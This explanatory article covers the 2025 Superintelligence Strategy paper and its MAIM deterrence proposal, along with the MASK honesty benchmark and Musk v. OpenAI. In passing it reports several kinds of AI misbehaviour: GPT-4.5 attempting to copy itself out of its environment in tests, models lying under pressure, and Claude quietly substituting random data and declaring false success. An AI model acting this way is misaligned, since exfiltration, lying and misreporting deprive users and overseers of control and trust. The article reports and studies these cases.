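# Superintelligence Strategy and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the debate that began in March 2025

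## The week to 6 March 2025: a new model, a court order and a test of AI honesty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* on 5 March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligent AI alone, and that this threat can become a stable form of deterrence, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Many terms in the debate that followed come from computing and nuclear strategy.

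Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as humans across the full range of cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival differ widely, partly because there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. The chips fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can find them and, in principle, attack them. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Because the weights are a file, a thief who copies them gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing.

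Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks first because the other could still destroy it in return. If one side could wipe out the other's whole arsenal in a single blow, it would no longer have this reason to hold back.

A national race for AGI already had official support in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb.

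Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional *Magic: The Gathering* player, writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The podcast notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* say he publishes five or more long posts a week and call the blog the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle. One of these posts is a weekly round-up of AI news, mostly quotations and links with his comments. Issue #106, of 6 March 2025, was titled "Not so Fast". The title referred to a new OpenAI model that was slow and only a modest advance, a judge's warning to OpenAI, Apple's delays with its assistant Siri, and some advice about coding too quickly with AI.

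The issue also covered the strategy paper, but only briefly. Mowshowitz mentioned it in the opening lines, as a further way of telling people "not so fast", and again lower down, in a few sentences with links to its short and long versions. Both times he wrote that he might return to it later, and the analysis came in a separate essay about a week afterwards. The issue does show what people who followed AI closely were arguing about when the paper came out.

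### GPT-4.5 and the question of timelines

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025. At the time, developers had two main ways to improve a language model. They could enlarge pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Or they could take a trained model and use reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to make it write out a long chain of working before it replies. Models trained the second way are called reasoning models. OpenAI chose the first method for GPT-4.5, putting more compute and data into pre-training and leaving out the chain of working.

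The new model had broader knowledge than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and many users liked its prose, but reasoning models stayed well ahead on problems that need several steps. At launch, OpenAI reported scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, of about 37% for GPT-4.5, 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model. Mowshowitz also thought GPT-4.5 a poor choice for ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, because the test favours reasoning models. GPT-4.5 did better where people judged by taste. It entered at the top of the Arena, a website whose visitors vote between two anonymous answers, but was one point behind Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, when the issue went out.

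Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-4.5 "isn't that much progress, but it definitely has its charms". He had applied the same standard to Grok 3 when the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed that it marked a new generation of models, objecting that using more compute to get similar results does not make a model a new generation. He still listed GPT-4.5 among the handful of tools he was using by default.

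In tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research, GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself out of its environment about 2% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, compared this to a small leak in a dam, which causes no flood today but would worry an engineer. The comparison is fair up to a point, though an attempt in a test falls some way short of a successful escape.

OpenAI opened GPT-4.5 to ordinary paying subscribers that same week. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper for developers, and in July it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

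For some readers, a disappointing large model confirmed a wider doubt about the existing approach to AI. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, predicted in the same week that this approach would bring shrinking gains, a good deal of hype, and regret among firms that replaced workers with language models at scale. Even so, he thought that few fundamental insights were still missing, and guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. Mowshowitz noted how little time so much scepticism had added to the forecast. As of December 2026, Ruthenis's near-term forecast looks wrong, since systems built on language models now prove long-open mathematical conjectures and finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. His guess about AGI, which amounts to a date between 2030 and 2040, is still open.

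### MASK: does the model say what it believes?

Hendrycks also contributed to another paper released that week, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which set out to measure AI honesty separately from accuracy. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, objected that many so-called honesty tests only check whether a model's answers are true. A model that knows more will score as more honest on such tests, even if it would readily state a falsehood when given a reason to.

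The researchers define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so as a working definition the researchers take a model's belief to be the answer it consistently gives to a neutral question.

Each test case starts from a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first receives a "pressure prompt", a realistic task in which a false statement would serve some goal, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions as a check. A second language model then reads the replies and records the answer each one commits to. The case counts as a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts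 a consistent belief. Evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no consistent belief do not count as lies.

Of the 1,500 cases, the team published 1,000 and kept 500 back to detect models tuned to the test. People wrote the pressure prompts because machine-written ones were poor and repetitive. The table shows results, in percent, for some of the models that Ren and colleagues tested. The first two columns don't add up to 100 because they leave out evasions, refusals and cases without a belief.

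| Model | Lied | Plainly honest | Lied at least once in ten tries | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 20.8 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.5 | 27.2 | not run | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 21.6 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

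Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten prominent models in the paper's headline comparison, and Grok 2 did worst. GPT-4.5 hardly differed from GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 1B, the very small model in the last row, lied least of all but was plainly honest in only 14% of cases. It has so little knowledge that it often has no belief to contradict.

The same effect complicates the finding on size. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). Mowshowitz suggested that because lying well takes skill, more capable models benefit from lying and learn to do it. The data only weakly support this. When the researchers left out cases in which a model had no belief, the link between size and lying weakened. On the stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts,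 the link disappeared. It is safer to conclude that scale makes models better informed but not more honest.

One check suggests that "lying" is often the right word for what the test catches. After GPT-4o had replied, the researchers took the pressure off and asked whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. The automated scoring agreed with human labelling 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150, so small gaps between models should not carry much weight, but the gap between Grok 2 and Claude is large.

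Mowshowitz thought the main lesson was that nobody knows how to make a language model stop lying. The paper's results support his view, at least for the older models on which the team tried two remedies. Neither remedy came close to removing the problem. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points, and adjusting the models' internal representations raised them by 7 and 13 points.

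A reader later commented beneath the newsletter that a version of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, had become the least dishonest model on Scale AI's public ranking. Researchers were still studying the problem going into 2026. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, a December 2025 paper on making models more honest by altering their internal activity, describes the benchmark as showing that even state-of-the-art models readily lie under pressure.

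Users were meanwhile reporting other problems with Claude, the model with the best headline score. The investor Martin Shkreli complained that, without telling him, Claude had given his trading code a fallback that generated random data, and that he had almost lost $100 million as a result. Another user, Arthur B, said that when a task was too hard, Claude would change the specification, build something pointless and announce success, then apologise when caught and do it again. These are anecdotes from social media, and the $100 million figure is Shkreli's own. They do point to a gap in MASK, which counts only explicit falsehoods and not withheld information, so it would not penalise a model for writing a program that runs on invented data without telling the user. Mowshowitz called the habit a bad sign for alignment but kept using Claude 3.7 for all his coding.

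### Musk v. OpenAI

The only call to slow down that had legal force came from a federal judge. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it more than $44 million. He left in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024, alleging that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a business. OpenAI was by then planning to become a for-profit company, and Musk wanted the court to block the change until the dispute could be settled at trial.

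On 4 March 2025, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal district judge in northern California, refused to grant a preliminary injunction (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). A preliminary injunction freezes a situation before the court has fully heard the evidence, so the standard for granting one is high. The court weighs whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, which side fairness favours, and what the public interest requires.

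Musk and his fellow plaintiffs had made four requests. The first concerned an alleged demand that OpenAI's investors not invest in competitors such as xAI. The judge found little evidence of this beyond newspaper articles, and noted that xAI had still raised over $11 billion. The second concerned people with ties to both Microsoft and OpenAI's board, but they had already left the board. The fourth, on self-dealing, failed because neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis belonged to any of the groups that California law allows to sue.

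The third request mattered most because it challenged the conversion itself. It depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would bind OpenAI to use the money only for the agreed charitable purpose. No contract or deed of gift set out terms, so Musk relied mainly on emails. In 2015 Altman had described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied, "Agree on all." In 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to stay a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the structure. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, and considered Musk's likelihood of success a toss-up.

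Mowshowitz reported the toss-up differently. He wrote that the open question was whether Musk had standing to bring the claim, and that if he did, the judge implicitly gave him a 75% to 90% chance of winning. The journalist Garrison Lovely and the podcaster Rob Wiblin read the ruling similarly. A reader of the newsletter then quoted the text back at Mowshowitz. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer who disclaims any legal training, argued the point at length.

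The readers were right that the trust was the main issue. The judge wrote that the "threshold question" was "whether a charitable trust was created". She dealt with standing on this claim in a footnote, where she found Musk's position as the donor sufficient for the purposes of the motion and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. It is easy to see why standing was mistaken for the main issue, because it did help to defeat the other three requests. Professional readers at the time also focused on the trust. Fortune (2025) reported that the whole case would depend on it, and Stanford Law School's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quotes Joseph Grundfest's view that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that the court needed more evidence.

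The judge's sympathetic remarks about the public interest and the balance of fairness applied only if a trust existed. Mowshowitz thought she had all but declared the case won, and hoped that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose standing nobody doubted, could take it up. To benefit from her remarks, an attorney general would first have had to prove the trust or find another basis for the claim, such as OpenAI's founding documents, which dedicate it to charitable purposes and rule out private gain. The judge did offer Musk a quick trial on this claim, as early as autumn 2025.

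OpenAI restructured before the trial. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. In October, after negotiations with both attorneys general, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board and a stake of about a quarter. SiliconANGLE's report on the verdict, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), gives the defendant's name as OpenAI Group PBC.

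That verdict came on 18 May 2026 and left the toss-up unresolved. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The time limits at issue were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal, which also reported that Musk planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge hinted an appeal would be difficult, because whether the time had run out was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

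## 5 March 2025: what the strategy paper proposed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) addressed governments, above all the US government. It came in a short version for general readers and a longer "expert version", which the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, recommended to people who work on policy. Nolan (2025) covered the paper for Fortune the morning after its release, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

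All three authors had ties to the industry or the government they were advising. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety and advised Musk's company xAI on safety. Wang's Scale AI prepared training data for AI developers and tested their models. Schmidt co-founded and chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation that works on technology and national security. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, described technology executives mixing with uniformed officers at the project's exhibition that June.

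### Rival states, terrorists and loss of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* first warns that AI could upset the balance between the great powers. It uses the term "strategic monopoly" for a lead so large that one state could dominate all others, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks admitted in his release post, *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, that this is a high bar, because the leading state would probably have to find a way around mutual assured destruction. It might, for example, learn to track submarines through the open ocean, or build a missile defence that could stop the warheads that survived a first strike. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would make such things possible. Hendrycks argued that a government that stands by while a rival builds superintelligence is betting that no such breakthrough remains to be found, and that few governments would take that bet.

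Terrorists are the second danger. Superintelligence Strategy cites the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, in which a religious sect killed 13 people, and predicts that AI with expert knowledge of virology or hacking will put much worse attacks within reach of small groups. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a group that doesn't care about its own survival.

The third danger is that people lose control of AI. This could happen gradually, as companies and armies hand over decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. Someone could also release a harmful AI agent on purpose. But *Superintelligence Strategy* gives most weight to an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation.

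Superintelligence Strategy illustrates this recursion with a simple example. Suppose a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then makes 10,000 copies of it. In principle, the copies would do as much work as a million human researchers, and they would work around the clock. Progress would not speed up a millionfold, since research also depends on experiments, which take chips and time however many researchers there are. The paper therefore also gives a much more modest figure. Even if a recursion made research only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of AI development into a single year.

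Two weeks after the release, Hendrycks gave a simpler version in an interview for the Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers, and asked listeners to imagine it with 100,000 excellent ones. He acknowledged that the basic idea goes back to Alan Turing. If each generation of AIs were better at designing the next, and the gains did not soon level off, the result could be a process called an intelligence explosion. People would have little time to check what the machines were building, and might not get a second chance if they made a mistake.

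Much of the paper's later argument depends on this example. A recursion is the most likely way both for a small lead to become a strategic monopoly and for a developer to lose control. A state that fears falling behind has a reason to start one early and supervise it lightly.

### Three strategies the authors reject

The simplest alternative is for governments to leave AI alone. On this view, companies should have no duty to test their models for dangerous abilities, chips should go to anyone who can pay, and developers should be free to publish the weights of their best models. Supporters expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think it favors attackers in the case of biological weapons and cyberattacks on power grids or water systems, because defenders are slow to distribute vaccines and repair old equipment. They do not consider the hands-off approach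 a serious national security strategy.

Superintelligence Strategy is also sceptical of a voluntary moratorium, under which developers would stop either immediately or once a model showed a hazardous ability. Armed forces want many of those abilities, including hacking. Without a way to check what the other side is doing, each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. Hendrycks also does not expect companies to stop voluntarily. He thinks competition determines most of what they do, and that campaigners would achieve more by pressuring governments than by asking OpenAI or Google for more safety research.

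"Superintelligence Strategy" most sharply criticises the monopoly strategy, the one with backing in Washington. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would gather the chips and the best researchers at a guarded site to build it first and stay ahead. Satellites would spot the site during construction, and foreign intelligence services would notice if several hundred leading scientists went missing. The paper says the plan assumes that rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone), and argues that they would attack the project instead. Hendrycks added in the interview that the Manhattan Project idea dated from a time when America's lead looked larger. By March 2025 Chinese developers had models of similar quality, and he no longer thought a US programme could count on a comfortable head start.

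### The claim that the standoff already exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff based on the threat of sabotage. It describes how powerful states will behave whether or not anyone plans it, and it advises governments to maintain the standoff deliberately. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

Superintelligence Strategy starts its description of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with the danger that a state close to superintelligence poses to its rivals. If the state keeps control of the system, it may be able to dictate terms to its rivals or disarm them. If it loses control, the system endangers everybody, including the rivals. A rival that believes someone might soon build superintelligent AI therefore has a reason to act before the project is finished, even if it has no view on how hard such a system is to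 control.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that accompanied the paper, applies this reasoning equally to the United States and China. In its example, Beijing is on the verge of a recursion and American companies are behind, so Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to reason the same way about an American project.

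Superintelligence Strategy argues that rivals would have the means to sabotage a large AI project as well as the motive. A frontier datacentre is easy to find and relies on equipment that outsiders can disrupt. No state can yet reliably defend a building on the surface against modern missiles. A government could put the chips deep underground, but the paper estimates that this would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, adding several years. It would also raise the cost enormously and make cooling harder. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could interfere during construction or threaten something else the builder valued. A state that tried to make itself safe from sabotage would therefore give its rivals plenty of warning and time.

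*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that a state seeking a monopoly must expect sabotage and may therefore decide not to try. According to the paper, this requires no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation. The paper compares MAIM to nuclear deterrence but does not suggest that MAIM replaces it. The nuclear standoff would remain, and the great powers would also share a vulnerability to sabotage of their AI projects.

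The authors are inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. They write in the abstract that "MAIM already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in." In the paper's accompanying Q&A, they write that the regime "may soon exist", and the TIME essay has much the same wording. Hendrycks was more cautious still in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, where he said that he was describing where the world might be later and that he didn't think the idea was on China's radar.

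The cautious version is better supported. The means of sabotage existed in March 2025, and perhaps the motive did too, but deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and a threat cannot deter either government if neither has thought about it. The wording is also inconsistent about whether states carry out sabotage or only threaten it. The summary in Hendrycks's release post says states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the later text of the paper says they threaten to do so. This small difference matters because a deterrent that works would rarely lead to actual sabotage.

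### The escalation ladder

If states threaten one another's AI projects, each needs to know how serious a given act is. Hendrycks and colleagues draw up an escalation ladder for AI, using nuclear strategists' term for an ordered list of hostile steps, from spying to open war.

Espionage is the lowest step of the escalation, since a state must find out what its rival is building and how far along it is before deciding on anything else. Next comes covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or disappoint without revealing that anyone caused it. AI training is hard to predict, so the victim may blame a poor result on bad luck. Above that are overt cyberattacks, which visibly disable a datacentre and leave the victim in little doubt that the attack is a warning.

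Physical strikes on datacentres are the fourth rung. Superintelligence Strategy includes them because a leader who feared domination or extinction might consider them, but it argues that the lower rungs would probably be enough. In the interview Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless". The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI and the dispute joins the older escalation ladders that lead towards conventional or nuclear war.

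The escalation ladder helps only if both sides interpret it the same way. A government that discovers an intrusion into a power station next to a datacentre has to decide whether it is a limited warning about an AI project or the start of a war. A limited warning is easier to believe if the rival has said in advance which projects it will act against, and roughly how. Superintelligence Strategy therefore calls for each side's willingness to sabotage to be common knowledge. It also calls for states to develop better cyber capabilities, so that a leader who feels compelled to act has an option short of a missile strike.

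### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* then moves from prediction to advice. Most of its recommendations to the great powers concern maintaining MAIM. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's political arm, called the paper "a call to action" in its statement *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*.

The oddest-sounding recommendation is that states should not protect their largest AI projects too well. The idea comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet strategists came to see that a good missile defence could be as alarming as a new weapon, because a country that could stop retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed to stay vulnerable. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the treaty as later amended allowed each of them one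 site with 100 interceptors. It also banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify giant datacentres. They warn that even a rumour of a bunker could persuade a rival that it had to act soon.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a mixed precedent for the paper's case. It lasted three decades, which shows that rivals can accept mutual vulnerability for a long time, but the United States withdrew in June 2002 and broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska within days. Interceptor sites are also easier to count than measures that secure a computer network.

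*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building large datacentres far from cities. Nuclear planners had a similar principle called city avoidance, under which the two sides aimed at military bases and spared towns. With AI, the difficulty is often the electricity supply. If a datacentre shares a power plant with a city, an attack on the plant also cuts off homes and hospitals, and the victim is much more likely to hit back hard. A remote site with its own power limits the damage and perhaps the anger.

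Another measure is to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Most datacentres run services such as chatbots, film recommendations and office software, and no government has good reason to attack them. But a datacentre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that states use their ability to sabotage as leverage to demand enough openness to tell an attempt to build superintelligence from a chatbot. It compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites.

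Not every dangerous AI ability would justify sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that skill in virology would give the superpowers a reason to cooperate, since both want to keep that skill from terrorists. An AI that could find nuclear submarines would be far more likely to provoke an attack.

An inspector who sees enough of an AI project to verify its compliance could also steal its secrets. Superintelligence Strategy proposes giving part of the job to AI. An AI inspector would work inside the facility, read the code and commands there, and report only whether the project was keeping to the agreed limits. In the simplest design, the report would be a single yes or no. The operators could delete the AI after its visit, whereas a human expert would remember what he had seen. The authors admit that this is speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and neither would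 accept one that the other had built in secret. Hendrycks asked in his release post for more technical work on the idea.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

Because deterrence does nothing about terrorists, the second part of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Superintelligence Strategy models this on controls over nuclear and chemical weapons, starting with AI chips. Advanced chips cost upwards of $30,000 each and come from a handful of factories, so governments can treat them somewhat like enriched uranium. They would record who owns each chip, punish smuggling more severely and check that obsolete chips had been destroyed. Some chips could also report their location, in some cases with only a software update. For datacentres, Hendrycks's post lists physical inspections and tamper-evident cameras that run around the clock.

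Chip controls of this kind would serve rivals as well as allies. The United States has an interest in Russia knowing where its nuclear material is, and the United States and China would likewise each prefer the other to keep track of its chips. Hendrycks separates this from the more contentious aim of denying chips to China. The paper is mostly about rogue states and groups.

Because chips are of little use to a terrorist without a model to run on them, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that companies guard model weights against criminals and disloyal employees. It also opposes the open release of models with advanced skills in virology or cyberattack. It recommends that companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need access to sensitive knowledge. In the interview, Hendrycks estimated that the testing needed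 before a release would take about a week, and thought that people who called this a heavy burden probably didn't know what they were doing.

Superintelligence Strategy calls for less security at AI laboratories than people who want them protected against every spy. Security specialists rank protection on a scale from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. Hendrycks recommends SL3 or SL4, enough to stop terrorists and most insiders, and considers SL5 much less important.

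Part of the reason is practical. Many researchers at American companies come from China or have family there, and a foreign government could put pressure on them through their relatives. The companies would lose much of their talent if they dismissed these researchers or required everyone to have a security clearance. Even then, securing the companies would take years, and employees' phones could still be hacked. Hendrycks also thinks that tight security would be harmful if it worked. If China could no longer see into American projects, it would have to guess how close they were to superintelligence, and a frightened government might overestimate. In his scheme, some successful spying makes the world safer because it lets each side confirm that the other is not about to pull far ahead.

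A superpower that can see into a laboratory may also be able to copy the model weights. That is a lot for a company that has spent billions on training to give up for the sake of stability, but Hendrycks and colleagues find it tolerable because the strategy aims to stop any one state from getting far ahead.

### Competing in other ways

The last part of the strategy is for states to continue their ordinary competition. They can compete over factories, robots, weapons and the use of AI in business without threatening one another's survival.

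"Superintelligence Strategy" treated making advanced AI chips at home as the most urgent task for the United States. Hendrycks estimated that companies in the West and allied countries accounted for more than 90% of the value added in the supply chain, but the last steps took place in Taiwan. A Chinese invasion or blockade would immediately end America's main advantage. He cited forecasts that put the chance of an invasion within the decade at 20% or more, and complained that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, had sent much of its money to Intel, which made no serious AI chips. The paper also called for a secure supply of drones and their parts, which depended heavily on China, and a careful introduction of AI into military command.

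Superintelligence Strategy proposes domestic legal duties for AI agents, which are systems that act on a person's behalf, for example by making purchases or sending messages. An agent should take reasonable care not to harm the public, should not lie, and should be loyal to the person it works for, much as a lawyer or a financial adviser must be. Hendrycks expected liability law to slow agents down a little and make them more expensive, and thought this acceptable. The paper also covers political stability, particularly how governments could soften the effects of rapid automation on workers and use AI to make better decisions.

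### How the standoff could end

Superintelligence Strategy does not propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its conclusion rejects both the view that AI will certainly bring disaster and the habit of ignoring the problem, and describes a way out of the standoff. If deterrence holds, states gain time for ordinary AI to spread through the economy and make people richer. Governments would then have more to lose from conflict and more to gain from trade, and relations between the powers might ease, as they did for a while in the Cold War.

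*Superintelligence Strategy* would allow an intelligence recursion only in those conditions. It would proceed slowly and with little tolerance for risk, and several countries would supervise it together after agreeing on how to share the benefits. Although the same process would justify sabotage if one state rushed into it alone, the joint project could in time produce a superintelligence. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this would come "much later on".

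## March to September 2025: objections to deterrence by sabotage, and the authors' replies

Most critics concentrated on the strategy paper's case for deterrence and had little quarrel with its proposals on chips, terrorism and economic competition. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published a commentary on 13 March 2025, eight days after the paper came out. In that commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that threats of sabotage would make the competition safer. Other critics followed in the spring and summer. On 22 September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered several of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They defended the whole scheme and conceded little.

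### Would governments believe the danger and act on it?

In his mid-March essay *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz listed the beliefs that MAIM requires. Every major power must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one other does too. Each must also expect that trying to build superintelligence would lead a rival to escalate, and that the escalation would either work or end in total war. He argued that MAIM does not exist without all of these beliefs, and found it strange to call MAIM the default.

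His precedent was North Korea, which correctly bet that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it from building a nuclear bomb. Superintelligence is much vaguer than a bomb, so a government wanting to avoid a confrontation could easily tell itself that nothing decisive was happening. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, added that existing norms favour the builder. Companies train large models every year and nobody objects, whereas a missile strike on a datacentre would shock the world. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to start treating a big training run almost as an act of war.

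Hendrycks and Khoja answered that spies and military hackers need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, since they do such work even when the stakes are low. They wrote that many American security analysts already understand the danger, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts don't. They expected norms to catch up, and pointed out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

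This reply is good on whether states would be aware of the threat, but weak on whether they would be willing to attack. American officials also understood North Korea's nuclear programme, and in 1994 they had plans to bomb its reactor at Yongbyon, but they never carried them out. Armed forces routinely prepare attacks, but a leader who orders one against a nuclear power takes an enormous risk. Hendrycks and Khoja did not discuss the North Korean case.

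Governments would also have to believe that a lead in AI could be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that it could be, because China was only about six months behind, could probably steal American model weights, and could protect its nuclear forces. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would give no state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence, since nobody could test either under real conditions and the other side could respond with decoys and new ways to deliver its warheads.

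Hendrycks and Khoja returned to the strategy paper's argument about an intelligence recursion, and noted that most frontier AI companies are planning for one. They don't need to prove that a recursion would produce a decisive lead, because leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller, one of the RAND commentators, notes in the same collection. A government that fears a disarming strike may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is impossible.

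In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review written after the reply appeared, Delaney roughly estimated the odds that deterrence would work if the United States led in AI and China threatened sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but 25% is much lower than one would expect if the standoff "already describes" the world.

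### What could a rival see?

In August the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the chips outsiders can count and the datacentres they can photograph are poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence, because progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. His example was the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies did on comparable models. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

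Arnold described two ways the United States could misjudge China's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and prompt an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. A government that knows it could miss the warning signs has a reason to strike early, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier. The RAND commentary called the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

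*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, published in April 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis argued that this plan was circular. A state needs inspections to see a violation, and it must see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it, but it gets the inspections only if the threat has already worked. A state could instead threaten targets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, but Abecassis thought other states would resist such blackmail.

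Hendrycks and Khoja replied that critics were blaming MAIM for the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argued that states will spy on one another, misjudge what they see and consider attacking, with or without a doctrine. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it could neither steal its rivals' models nor disrupt their work. MAIM, in their view, at least gives states a reason to negotiate over transparency.

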